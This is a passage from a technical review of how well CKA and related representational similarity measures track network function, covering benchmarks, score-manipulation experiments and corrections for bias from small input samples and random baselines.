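where $\delta_i$ is the difference between a version's two ranks and $n$ is the number of versions. Here it comes to $1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. A measure with the versions in the right order would score 1, and one with no relation to accuracy would score about 0.

This test depends only on the order of the scores, so a measure can do well even if its scores hardly change. Within a single network, both CKA distance and Procrustes distance grow with every component deleted. They therefore rank the trimmed versions identically and would get the same correlation however the deletions affected the probe. CKA can do worse than Procrustes distance only when the set also contains networks with other seeds, as in the example. The test still compares deletions with differences between seeds, but no longer uses a single cut-off.

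### Where CKA did best and where every measure failed

Ding and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT and to ResNet-14, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. These are the Spearman correlations, averaged over layers where the team tested several:

| What varies | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed, BERT | Probe on QNLI | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
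| Layer and seed, BERT | Probe on SST-2 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deletion and seed, BERT | Probe on SST-2 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Antonymy stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Layer and seed, ResNet-14 | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
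| Layer and seed, ResNet-14 | Probe on SVHN | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Training seed, ResNet-14 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

QNLI is the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. There are no PWCCA results for the image networks because they had more units than there were inputs.

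CKA performed best whenever the layer varied. On BERT, it led Procrustes distance by a small margin and PWCCA by a larger one. On the image networks, CKA and Procrustes were practically tied, and Procrustes was slightly ahead under Kendall's correlation, another way of comparing rankings. Changing the layer affects probe accuracy a lot, from near chance to roughly 70% or more on QNLI according to the plots by Ding and colleagues, while changing the seed has little effect. A measure therefore does well on this test if it puts layers far apart and seeds close together, the same property that made CKA good at matching layers.

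The deletion benchmark combined ten pretraining seeds with 14 levels of deletion, and the team repeated it for each of the last five layers. CKA averaged 0.751, the lowest of the three measures but still high, even though it had just failed the threshold test. The choice of levels helps explain the high score, because four of the 14 leave 18 components or fewer, beyond the point where CKA distance exceeds the distance between seeds. The gap between CKA and Procrustes distance varies by layer. In the last layer they scored 0.766 and 0.932, but two layers earlier they scored 0.818 and 0.873.

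HANS, the set of sentence pairs mentioned earlier, exposes a reliance on shared words. The team computed the representations on ordinary sentences, not on HANS, so all three measures gave some indication of how a network would behave on inputs that weren't used to compute them. CKA was the weakest on average, with large differences between layers. It was slightly ahead of the other two in layers 6 and 7, at 0.641 and 0.658, but by layer 12 it had dropped to 0.192, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes distance and 0.574 for PWCCA. Resampling the 100 networks 2,000 times showed that CKA's deficit in layers 8 to 12 was statistically significant.

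No measure was of much use on the remaining tests. One stress test uses sentence pairs that depend on opposites, and the other uses pairs that depend on numbers. The 100 networks came from combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. CKA had the highest correlation on the numerical test, but it was only 0.122, and in most layers the results for all measures were compatible with chance. CIFAR-10C consists of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The 100 image networks varied considerably in accuracy on it, from roughly 23% to 40% under Gaussian noise. CKA's correlation with these differences averaged 0.057 and ranged from −0.145 to 0.161 across corruptions.

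Ding and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the failures on the stress tests. Accuracy varied less than on HANS, so there was less to detect, and differences from pretraining and fine-tuning may be hard to capture at once. CKA's insensitivity to small components can't be the main problem here, because Procrustes distance and PWCCA failed too. Across all the language tests, the three measures had similar averages of 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. The argument for Procrustes distance was that it never fell far behind the best measure.

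### ReSi: six tests and 24 measures

Three measures and two families of networks are a narrow basis for general advice. The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets. The networks classify images, text or the nodes of graphs, such as papers in a citation network. All but one of the tests use the last hidden layer.

| Test | Networks compared | What a good measure should do |
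|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Same training, different seeds | Give lower similarity to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy |
| Output difference | Same training, different seeds | Give lower similarity to pairs whose individual outputs differ more |
| Label randomization | Trained with different shares of random labels | Separate the groups |
| Shortcut affinity | Trained with more or less reliable hints to the label, such as a colored dot | Separate the groups |
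| Augmentation | Trained on more or less distorted inputs | Separate the groups |
| Layer monotonicity | Layers within one network | Give lower similarity to layers further apart |

Across all the tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures how much an input's nearest neighbors overlap between two representations, ranked first for images. Another neighbor-based measure ranked first for graphs. Procrustes distance was always in the top half. No measure did well everywhere, and Klabunde and colleagues advise choosing one to suit the task.

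A rank only compares CKA with the other measures, so first place for language doesn't mean that CKA tracked function closely. The detailed results divide quite sharply according to how different the networks were. On the shortcut test for images, CKA scored two networks from the same group higher than two from different groups 100% of the time, after rounding, for 11 of the 14 combinations of network and dataset. The lowest rate was 75%, and an uninformative measure would get about 50%.

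When only the seed differed, CKA did much worse. Its correlation with the accuracy difference was positive and statistically significant in just 6 of 30 combinations across images, text and graphs. Even that count may be too high, because each network appears in several pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The highest correlation, 0.90, came from a large vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Most other measures also did well on that network, so its copies probably differed more than usual. Procrustes distance did no better overall than CKA, also with 6 of 30.

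Accuracy is a coarse target, though. When Klabunde and colleagues compared the class probabilities that the networks gave for each input, the differences correlated significantly with CKA in 15 of the 30 combinations and with Procrustes distance in 14. So CKA carries some information about how outputs differ between seeds, but not dependably. Its correlation was 0.48 for BERT on SST-2 and −0.13 for one of the image networks on ImageNet-100.

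The groups in the other tests were different by construction. The team trained networks at several levels of label noise, shortcut reliability and distortion, then dropped levels whose accuracies were too close to their neighbors'. This is reasonable for a benchmark that needs a known right answer, but it removes the subtle cases. Even when the groups clearly differ, a low rate doesn't always mean the measure is flawed. CKA separated the label-randomization groups perfectly in all five convolutional networks on ImageNet-100, but its rate was only 62% to 66% in the three ResNets on CIFAR-100. There is little reason to expect networks that memorize random labels to resemble one another, so the assumption that members of a group should look alike may not hold.

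### Comparing trained and untrained image networks

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) reached a more favorable verdict on CKA in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They tested 19 image networks on 20 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy photographs, flowers and faces. For each network, they trained a linear readout on a late layer, usually the one before the output. They compared the networks' behavior in several ways, such as whether two networks got the same images right or confused the same classes. For each set of images, they made one table of the behavioral similarity between every pair of networks, averaged across these comparisons, and one table for each representational similarity measure, including CKA.

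The correlation between the tables was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, and 0.53 for representational similarity analysis, which compares the rank order of distances between inputs. It was 0.30 for linear predictivity, a common choice in neuroscience, and 0.22 for CCA. Because the team compared individual errors as well as overall success, these results are stronger evidence about behavior than a correlation with accuracy would be.

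The correlation also depends on which networks were in the sample. The 19 networks included untrained versions of four designs, so at least 66 of the 171 pairs contained a network with random weights. The behavioral measures easily separated trained from untrained networks but hardly distinguished convolutional networks from transformers. A similarity measure can therefore get a high correlation largely by separating trained networks from untrained ones.

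Bo and colleagues report a separation index $d'$, the difference between the average similarity of trained pairs and that of mixed pairs, divided by the typical spread. It was 3.73 for Procrustes distance and 1.68 for the behavioral measure that separated them least. If Procrustes distance and behavior were related only through this separation, and not among the trained networks, the correlation between them would still be roughly 0.55. The observed correlation of 0.70 therefore leaves some room for finer agreement, but less than a reader might infer from that figure alone.

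The team say they tested coarse distinctions and left differences in initialization and small design changes to future work. Their result supports using CKA to find out whether one network has learned anything like what another has learned, but gives much less support to using it to find out whether two well-trained networks will make the same mistakes.

### Why CKA can pass these tests and fail on deletions

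Training a network, corrupting half of its labels or moving several layers along usually changes the largest principal components of the activations, and CKA changes with them. Small components may change as well, but CKA can rank the networks correctly without detecting those changes. Deleting components from the smallest up, by contrast, leaves the largest ones unchanged and removes the rest.

Well-trained networks with different seeds share much of their large-scale structure, and their remaining differences may or may not affect behavior. CKA's results were correspondingly mixed. They were useful on HANS in the middle layers, weak in the last layer, and close to zero on CIFAR-10C. The size of the functional difference also matters. HANS accuracies spanned nearly 60 points, and all the measures detected some of the variation. When differences are smaller, variation unrelated to the chosen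 task can easily obscure the relevant variation.

The choice of readout matters as well. The deletion experiment probed for sentiment in a network that had not been trained to classify it, so there was no particular reason for that information to be in the largest components. The ReSi networks, by contrast, had all learned the task used to evaluate them, and they were compared at the layer just before the classifier. Training tends to make task information prominent there, as the CIFAR-10 comparison by Kornblith and colleagues suggested. CKA would probably do better in a deletion test on such a layer, at least for the task the network had learned.

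### Is deletion too artificial?

The 97% figure shouldn't be read as an error rate, because the deletion test doesn't measure how often CKA misleads people in practice. Nobody uses a copy of BERT with 745 components missing from its last layer, and ordinary training may never produce two networks that match in their largest components and share nothing else. The test also deletes the smallest components first, which keeps CKA higher than deleting any other set of the same size.

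A claim that two networks work alike because their CKA is high rules out every important difference between them, including differences that training rarely produces. One counterexample is enough to show that the score can't support that claim on its own. Deletions also have an advantage over comparisons of separately trained networks, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. In those comparisons, a low correlation might come from the measure, the choice of layer or a task that the layer doesn't much affect.

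The HANS results are the best evidence that the weakness also appears in unedited networks. Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT there, with nothing deleted, and in the later layers CKA correlated significantly less with behavior than the other measures did. They suggest that CKA's insensitivity to smaller components may be part of the reason. But they didn't check which components accounted for the difference, and CKA was no worse than the other measures in layers 6 and 7. A more direct test would be to delete components from the same 100 networks and see when the correlation with HANS disappears.

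## Optimising networks and data to reach a chosen CKA score

The deletion tests altered a representation and then measured the change in CKA. Researchers can also choose a CKA score first and train a network to reach it. CKA changes smoothly with the activations, so gradient descent can push the score toward the chosen value while a second loss term keeps the network's outputs close to the originals. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) did this with image networks in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* and found that large changes in CKA usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

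### Training a network toward a chosen CKA map

A CKA map is the grid of CKA scores between every pair of layers in a network. Researchers often use these maps to infer how a network divides up its work. Davari and colleagues took a trained network $f_{\theta^*}$ and continued training it to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(X),\, f_\theta(X)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \ln\cosh\big(M_{ij} - T_{ij}\big)$$

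Here $X$ is the set of training images, $M$ is the network's current CKA map and $T$ is the target map. The first term, called a distillation loss, penalizes differences between the new network's outputs and the original's. The second penalizes the gap between the two maps, roughly in proportion to its square when the gap is small.

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. It started at 500, and the team adjusted it throughout training. When validation accuracy had fallen by more than a set tolerance, they multiplied $\lambda$ by 0.8, which gave the outputs more influence. Otherwise they divided it by 0.8, which gave the map more influence.

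Their main test network had eight convolutional layers followed by a classifier, and it scored 85.9% on CIFAR-10. They trained it toward three different targets using linear CKA, then repeated the exercise with the RBF kernel at three widths $\sigma$, given as fractions of the median distance between inputs. These are the test accuracies afterwards:

| Target | Linear | RBF, 0.2 | RBF, 0.4 | RBF, 0.8 |
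|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 85.3% | 81.7% | 84.3% |

Raising CKA reduced accuracy only slightly in every case, while lowering it sometimes reduced accuracy by several points. The pattern was the same in a small vision transformer, whose accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.3% and 88.5% for the two targets that raised CKA, but to 85.2% for the one that lowered it. The maps were computed with debiased CKA, so the inflation caused by having few inputs and many units can't explain the high scores.

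To show how freely they could shape the CKA maps, the team also used drawings of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword as targets. The resulting maps closely resembled the drawings, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. The match wasn't exact because the team allowed only a small loss of accuracy. Allowing a larger loss gave a closer match but a less accurate classifier.

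Davari and colleagues also studied the runs of consecutive, highly similar layers that researchers had found in large networks. They trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, at its standard width and at two, four and five times that width. They then trained the wide networks for another 15 epochs with the standard network's CKA map as the target, which made their maps nearly identical to it. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

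The new maps also stayed much the same on scans of lymph node tissue, which look very different from the CIFAR-10 photographs used in training. So the wide networks could be accurate without their distinctive maps, and a difference between two maps is weak evidence that wide and narrow networks solve the task differently.

### What the accuracy figures establish

When all the layers were made dissimilar, the scores fell but accuracy barely changed, which is a failure of specificity. Making the first and last layers similar exposed something closer to a failure of sensitivity. Their score was high, even though the first layer combines pixels from patches only three pixels wide and can't compute what the whole network computes. These results show why Kornblith and colleagues needed classifiers on each layer to support their reading of high scores among late layers. Davari and colleagues didn't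 train such classifiers on the manipulated layers, so it isn't known how much class information each one held.

Networks with similar accuracy can also make different predictions. Two networks with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.4% could disagree on from 0.5% to 28.7% of the images. The distillation term pushes them toward agreement, but the team reported accuracies, not agreement rates. They also got similar maps and accuracies after replacing the distillation term with an ordinary classification loss, which does not train the new network to repeat the original's mistakes.

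On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10C, the original network averaged 66.0% accuracy, and the three networks manipulated with linear CKA averaged 65.7%, 66.0% and 65.5%. They had trained only on clean images. The manipulation therefore had little effect on average robustness to these corruptions, although individual predictions may still have changed.

### Moving a group of inputs far away

Davari and colleagues also proved a theorem about one simple way to lower CKA. Take a centered representation $X$ and make a copy in which a subset $S$ of the inputs stays where it is, while all the others move a distance $c$ in one direction. They call this a subset translation. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

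$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(X) = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$. The first factor is 1 when $S$ is half the data, and close to $\rho$ when $S$ is small. In the second factor, $\bar{x}_S$ is the average representation of the inputs in $S$. The factor is the squared distance from $\bar{x}_S$ to the overall average, divided by the mean squared length of all the representations, so it is near zero if $S$ is a random sample of inputs. The last factor contains the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. This ratio equals 1 if one principal component holds all the variance, and $p$ if $p$ components share it equally.

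The formula doesn't depend on the direction of the move or on the labels. After a large enough move, one component dominates the copy, and it distinguishes only the inputs that moved from those that didn't. By the spectral form of CKA, the score then depends on how much of the original's variance separates the same two groups. The formula gives the same value whether $S$ is the group that moves or the group that stays.

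The limit can be well above zero. Suppose a representation contains ten classes of equal size, each a tight cluster, all the same distance apart. Moving one class gives a first factor of 1/9, a second factor of 1 and a participation ratio of 9, so CKA falls to 1/3. With only two tight clusters of equal size, the limit is 1, because the separation between them is already the only structure in the original representation.

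In one corollary, $S$ is a single input. With 10,000 inputs of equal length spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the limit is about 0.001. In the earlier calculation, rotating one input's representation by 90 degrees lowered CKA by only 0.0002, so the effect depends heavily on how far away the input ends up. Moving it by about 32 times the typical length lowers CKA to roughly 0.7, and moving it by 100 times that length lowers CKA to 0.1. Davari and colleagues also had to move single points a relatively large distance in a real network's representation to lower the score.

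Another corollary describes a case in which the function plainly stays the same. Suppose a flat boundary, or hyperplane, separates $S$ from the other inputs, and let $w$ be the direction at right angles to it. If the others move in a direction $v$ parallel to the boundary, then

$$\langle w,\, x + cv\rangle = \langle w, x\rangle + c\,\langle w, v\rangle = \langle w, x\rangle$$

The same linear classifier therefore separates the two groups with the same margin however far they move, yet CKA still falls to the limit in the theorem. The move also leaves a later layer's output unchanged if that layer's weight vectors are orthogonal to $v$.

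The team tested this on a convolutional network of the kind Kornblith and colleagues had used. They took the network's representations just before the output for 10,000 training images and trained a linear classifier that got about 91% of them right. They then moved the representations of one class at a time in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved representations quickly fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both with more than 90% accuracy. CKA fell below the 1/3 in the idealized example, probably because images within a real class vary a lot.

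Using an RBF kernel does little to prevent this. In an artificial test, Davari and colleagues filled two 1,000-dimensional cubes with 10,000 random points each and moved one cube away from the other. The theorem puts the limit for linear CKA at about 0.11. Both linear CKA and RBF CKA with wider kernels fell below 0.2, even though no point had moved relative to others in its cube. With $\sigma$ at 0.2 times the median distance, RBF CKA didn't change, but they consider that setting much less informative because it captures only very local relationships.

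### How the optimized network raised its scores

The theorem explains low scores, but distant inputs can also produce high ones. A single very long input did so in the earlier example, and a group of less extreme inputs has the same effect. If two unrelated representations of 10,000 inputs are each spread evenly over 100 dimensions, moving the same 100 inputs in both by ten times the typical length raises CKA from about 0.01 to 0.99.

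The optimizer seems to have found this shortcut. Davari and colleagues trained a network to make all its layers similar, then plotted its last hidden layer. Part of one class lay far from all the other images, though the objective did not require this. They plotted only that layer, so it is an inference that the same images dominated the earlier layers too. Nguyen and colleagues had already found the same kind of structure in ordinary networks, which were not trained to manipulate CKA. In those networks, a small group of images with similar image statistics produced the runs of similar layers.

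### How far the results reach

Davari and colleagues write that "it is not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA", and they acknowledge that many applications may never involve the problematic transformations. They see the greatest need for caution when researchers don't know or control how a network was produced, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. They recommend using several similarity measures together.

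Optimizing directly for a change in CKA favors solutions that exploit the measure's weaknesses, whereas ordinary training does not specifically favor them. The experiments show which combinations of CKA score and accuracy are possible, but not how often they arise without deliberate optimization.

Later work found that the altered networks can lie very close to the originals. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Many small changes to such a network's weights hardly affect its outputs. Their method repeatedly makes one of these changes, chosen to lower CKA, and then takes a few gradient steps to restore the original outputs. They matched the outputs on 512 photographs of places and minimized the highest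 CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original.

The weights changed by only 1.3%, measured by their norm. The new network kept the original's top predictions on the 512 photographs, which is stronger evidence of unchanged function than equal accuracy. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point, although the method used no ImageNet images to constrain it. Yet its highest CKA with the original was lower than that of all seven other trained vision models and even an untrained transformer.

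A score based on how much each image's nearest neighbors overlap also fell, although the method hadn't targeted it. Moving a group of images as a block should hardly change that score, because most of them keep the same neighbors. The method therefore probably did more than move a few inputs far away.

Huang and colleagues also trained small recurrent networks to remember three binary values, then steered them toward low CKA. The steered networks still solved the task with more than 99.9% accuracy, but the one they tested for robustness recovered less well when the team disturbed its hidden activity. The low score accompanied a difference in robustness that accuracy didn't reveal. The method preserves outputs only approximately and on a finite set of inputs, so behavior on other inputs can change.

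Raising CKA between networks with different functions is even easier if we can add units. Suppose we copy network B's hidden units into network A and give them outgoing weights of zero. A's outputs stay the same, but its matrix of inner products becomes $K_A + s^2K_B$, where $s$ scales the copied activations. If the two original matrices are uncorrelated and have equal norms, CKA between the enlarged A and B is $s^2/\sqrt{1+s^4}$, which is already 0.994 at $s = 3$.

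*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this kind of change on networks that learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced two families of solutions that computed different functions, and their inner-product matrices were nearly uncorrelated. Adding, duplicating and rescaling units made networks from opposite families look highly similar without changing what either computed. The same operations made networks with identical functions look unrelated. The team compared uncentered inner products rather than CKA, but the calculation above also applies to centered ones.

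*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a related result about low scores: task-irrelevant parts of a representation can dominate a comparison based on similarities between inputs, making functionally equivalent networks appear arbitrarily different. The paper derives analogous results for linear CKA.

Optimizing CKA can nevertheless have useful effects. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to make the members of an ensemble learn different features by lowering the CKA between them. In image classification, linear probes trained on these ensembles did substantially better than probes trained on ordinary ensembles, whose members differed only in their random seeds. In language modeling, no version of the method outperformed ordinary ensembles on unfamiliar text.

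### Turning noise into data that resemble brain recordings

Cloos and colleagues optimized data directly, without a network. They started with a matrix of random numbers the same size as a set of recordings from monkey brains, and used gradient ascent to change the numbers and raise the matrix's similarity score with the recordings. During the optimization, they trained linear classifiers to read information about the monkey's task from the synthetic data. If a high score guaranteed that this information was present, the classifiers should have done as well on high-scoring synthetic data as on the recordings.

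Two of the datasets came from similar experiments in which monkeys watched moving colored dots and had to report either the color or the direction of motion, depending on a cue. The classifiers' targets were the color, the direction, the cue and the monkey's response. Each target had two possible values, so guessing would be right half the time.

For recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in eye movements, synthetic data with a CKA of 0.9 encoded all four variables less well than the recordings did, while synthetic data with a Procrustes score near 0.9 encoded them equally well. On their project page, Cloos and colleagues report that a Procrustes score above about 0.8 was enough for synthetic data to encode the variables as well as these recordings did, and a score above about 0.5 was enough for recordings from the prefrontal cortex. Even with a CKA close to the maximum of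 1, synthetic data still didn't encode the variables as well as the frontal eye field recordings.

Comparing the measures at a score of 0.9 makes CKA look somewhat worse than it should, because the two scores use different scales. Cloos and colleagues convert the Procrustes cosine into an angle and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so a Procrustes score of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of 0.988, and scores of 0.8 and 0.5 correspond to cosines of 0.95 and 0.71. CKA is itself a cosine, and a CKA of 0.9 would be only 0.71 on the angular scale. The main result doesn't depend on the scale, because rescaling CKA doesn't solve the problem if the variables remain poorly encoded when CKA is almost 1.

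This again happens because CKA gives more weight to large components. Decoding the task variables from the recordings required at least several principal components. In a simplified dataset with two components of equal variance, optimization captured both at similar scores, whichever measure the team used. As the second component's variance shrank, CKA could come close to 1 before the synthetic data captured that component, while a good Procrustes distance required capturing it much earlier. Random data with the same variances as the recordings gave nearly the same curves, so the effect depends on how variance is distributed rather than on anything specific to brains.

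This matters because researchers often rank models by how closely they resemble a brain. Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks trained on the dot tasks with the recordings. Which networks were most similar depended on the measure, and so did whether the networks beat a simple baseline. The baseline was each neuron's activity averaged over all the experimental conditions, which keeps its typical time course but removes the differences between conditions. A model that doesn't clearly beat this baseline may have matched nothing related to the monkey's decision.

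Decoding the cue well from synthetic data doesn't prove that the data faithfully match the prefrontal recordings. At a Procrustes score of 0.9, the cue was easier to decode from the synthetic data than from the recordings. The team suspected that optimization had removed noise, but deleting the recordings' smallest components reproduced only part of the improvement in decoding.

The experiment shows that high-scoring data can lack task information, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in trained models. Many different datasets have a CKA of 0.9 with the same recordings, and gradient ascent from noise favors some of them because it tends to capture the recordings' largest components first. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the optimizer as well as the similarity measure.

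## High scores between random, untrained or unrelated representations

A CKA score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how high two unrelated representations would score on the same inputs. Standard CKA can exceed 0.9 for two random matrices when there are few inputs and many units. Even with many inputs, two untrained networks can score close to 1 just because they process the same images. These high scores occur without the deliberate optimization used to reshape the CKA maps.

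### How too few inputs inflate the score

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are matrices of independent standard Gaussian entries, with $n$ rows for inputs and $p$ columns for units. Each diagonal entry of $K = XX^\top$ is the squared length of one input's representation. It is a sum of $p$ squares, so it is close to $p$. The other entries average about zero, with variance about $p$. The same is true of $L = YY^\top$.

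In $\langle K, L\rangle$, the off-diagonal products are positive as often as negative and largely cancel. The $n$ diagonal products are all positive, and together they contribute about $np^2$. The squared norm of each matrix is about $np^2$ from the diagonal plus $n^2p$ from everything else. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{p+n}$$

For 2,000 units and 200 inputs this is 0.91, and for 512 units and 10,000 inputs it is about 0.05. Murphy and colleagues give a nearly identical approximation that also covers representations of different widths $p$ and $q$:

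$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n+1}\cdot\frac{q}{q+n+1}}$$

Real activations are correlated, so the number of units overstates the problem. A more general result comes from shuffling the rows of $Y$, so that each input's representation in $X$ is paired with a random input's representation in $Y$. Averaged over all possible shuffles, standard CKA is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)\,\mathrm{PR}(Y)}}{n-1}$$

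where PR is the participation ratio, the estimate of effective dimensions that appeared in the theorem on subset translations. Two layers with 100,000 units but only 20 effective dimensions would average 0.02 on 1,000 shuffled inputs. Width therefore inflates the score only to the extent that it adds effective dimensions.

### Removing the bias

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, debiased CKA leaves it out. We set the diagonal of $K$ to zero and replace every other entry with

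$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{lj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m} K_{lm}$$

The diagonal stays at zero. This is ordinary centering with the divisors adjusted for the missing entries. We do the same to $L$, then take the cosine as before. Unrelated representations now score close to zero on average, and individual scores can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The approximation above predicts that standard CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. It can't go much higher unless the first matrix also has more columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

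They then compared two image networks with human brain recordings. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, for responses to 720 photographs, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, for responses to 1,854. As controls, they replaced the recordings with random numbers or shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the photographs. Standard CKA gave high scores to the random numbers. It scored correctly ordered fMRI data only slightly higher than shuffled data, and correctly ordered MEG data no higher. Debiased CKA was about zero for both controls and for correctly ordered MEG data, but slightly positive for correctly ordered fMRI data. Only the debiased scores reproduced the established pattern in which early visual areas best match a network's early layers and later areas best match its later layers.

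The size of a brain region can also distort the standard score. The primary visual cortex had an average of 997 measurement points per person, and the left fusiform face area had 112. With 720 photographs, random data with 997 points would score about twice as high against a given layer as random data with 112 points.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA partly detects the general structure of brain data, because shuffled recordings still scored above zero and their scores differed from those of random numbers. A simpler explanation, based on the shuffling formula, is that real recordings have fewer effective dimensions than random matrices of the same size.

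Debiased CKA underestimates the true score on average when researchers record only some of a brain's neurons, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If both populations have $\gamma$ effective dimensions and researchers sample $Q$ neurons from each, the expected score is roughly the true one divided by $1 + (\gamma-1)/Q$. With 300 dimensions and 200 neurons, two perfectly matching populations would score about 0.40. This matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit. For brains, a low debiased score may only be the result of sampling too few neurons.

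### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two untrained networks that see the same images have statistically related activations, so debiasing doesn't bring their score down to zero. For example, a linear layer with random weights $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, so the inner product between two inputs' activations is $x^\top W^\top W x'$. If the layer has many units, $W^\top W$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the inner products between activations are nearly proportional to those between the raw inputs. The same holds for a second random layer, so the two score close to 1 however many inputs we use.

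The formula by Chun and colleagues applies to random layers, which they used in their artificial test. It gives an expected score of about 0.98 when the inputs vary equally in 10 dimensions and each layer has 512 units. Photographs vary much more along some directions, such as overall brightness, than along others, so even fairly narrow random layers can preserve much of the similarity structure among photographs.

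In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. The first layers of the random pair had a CKA of 0.99. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have been more alike than the random pair.

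To correct for the inputs, Cui and colleagues take each layer's inner-product matrix and subtract the best-fitting multiple of the raw images' inner-product matrix. They then discard any negative eigenvalues and compute CKA on what remains. After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. But the demonstration used standard CKA on only 20 images, so the small sample may also have inflated the original scores.

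A larger test used the full CIFAR-10 test set. The team compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 others trained on CIFAR-10, and checked whether each pair scored above the range for random networks. They made the random networks either by adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. These are the shares of trained pairs that scored above the random range:

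| Block of layers | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third block, the ordinary CKA result depends entirely on which kind of random network is the baseline. From the fifth block on, almost no trained pair scored above the random range, even after the correction. Cui and colleagues suspect that the deeper layers really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have different classes. A high ordinary CKA score in those blocks would still not be evidence that the two networks had learned similar things.

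Removing the inputs' influence helped separate trained networks from random ones, but it hardly helped predict how trained networks differ in behavior. Among 50 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed, the correction raised the average rank correlation between CKA distance and differences in accuracy on corrupted images from 0.139 to 0.145.

There is also a case against subtracting the similarities among raw images. If two networks both preserve these similarities, later layers in each can use them, so the networks do share something. The correction is better suited to studying what training added than what information the layers contain.

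### Trained, memorizing and untrained networks

Davari and colleagues trained one copy of a small convolutional network to classify CIFAR-10 images correctly, trained another to memorize random labels for the same images, and left a third untrained. The early layers of the correctly trained network had fairly high CKA scores with those of both other networks, whether or not the networks started from the same random seed. The team used a debiased estimator, so a shortage of inputs doesn't explain the high scores.

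The filters in the first two layers, small patterns of weights that the network slides across an image, looked drastically different in the three networks. A rotated set of filters can look different and still carry the same information, so this alone doesn't prove a difference in function. Probes are better evidence, and their accuracy at predicting the true classes of new images depended on which network the layer came from. The high scores were therefore a failure of sensitivity, because the layers were not equally useful for the task.

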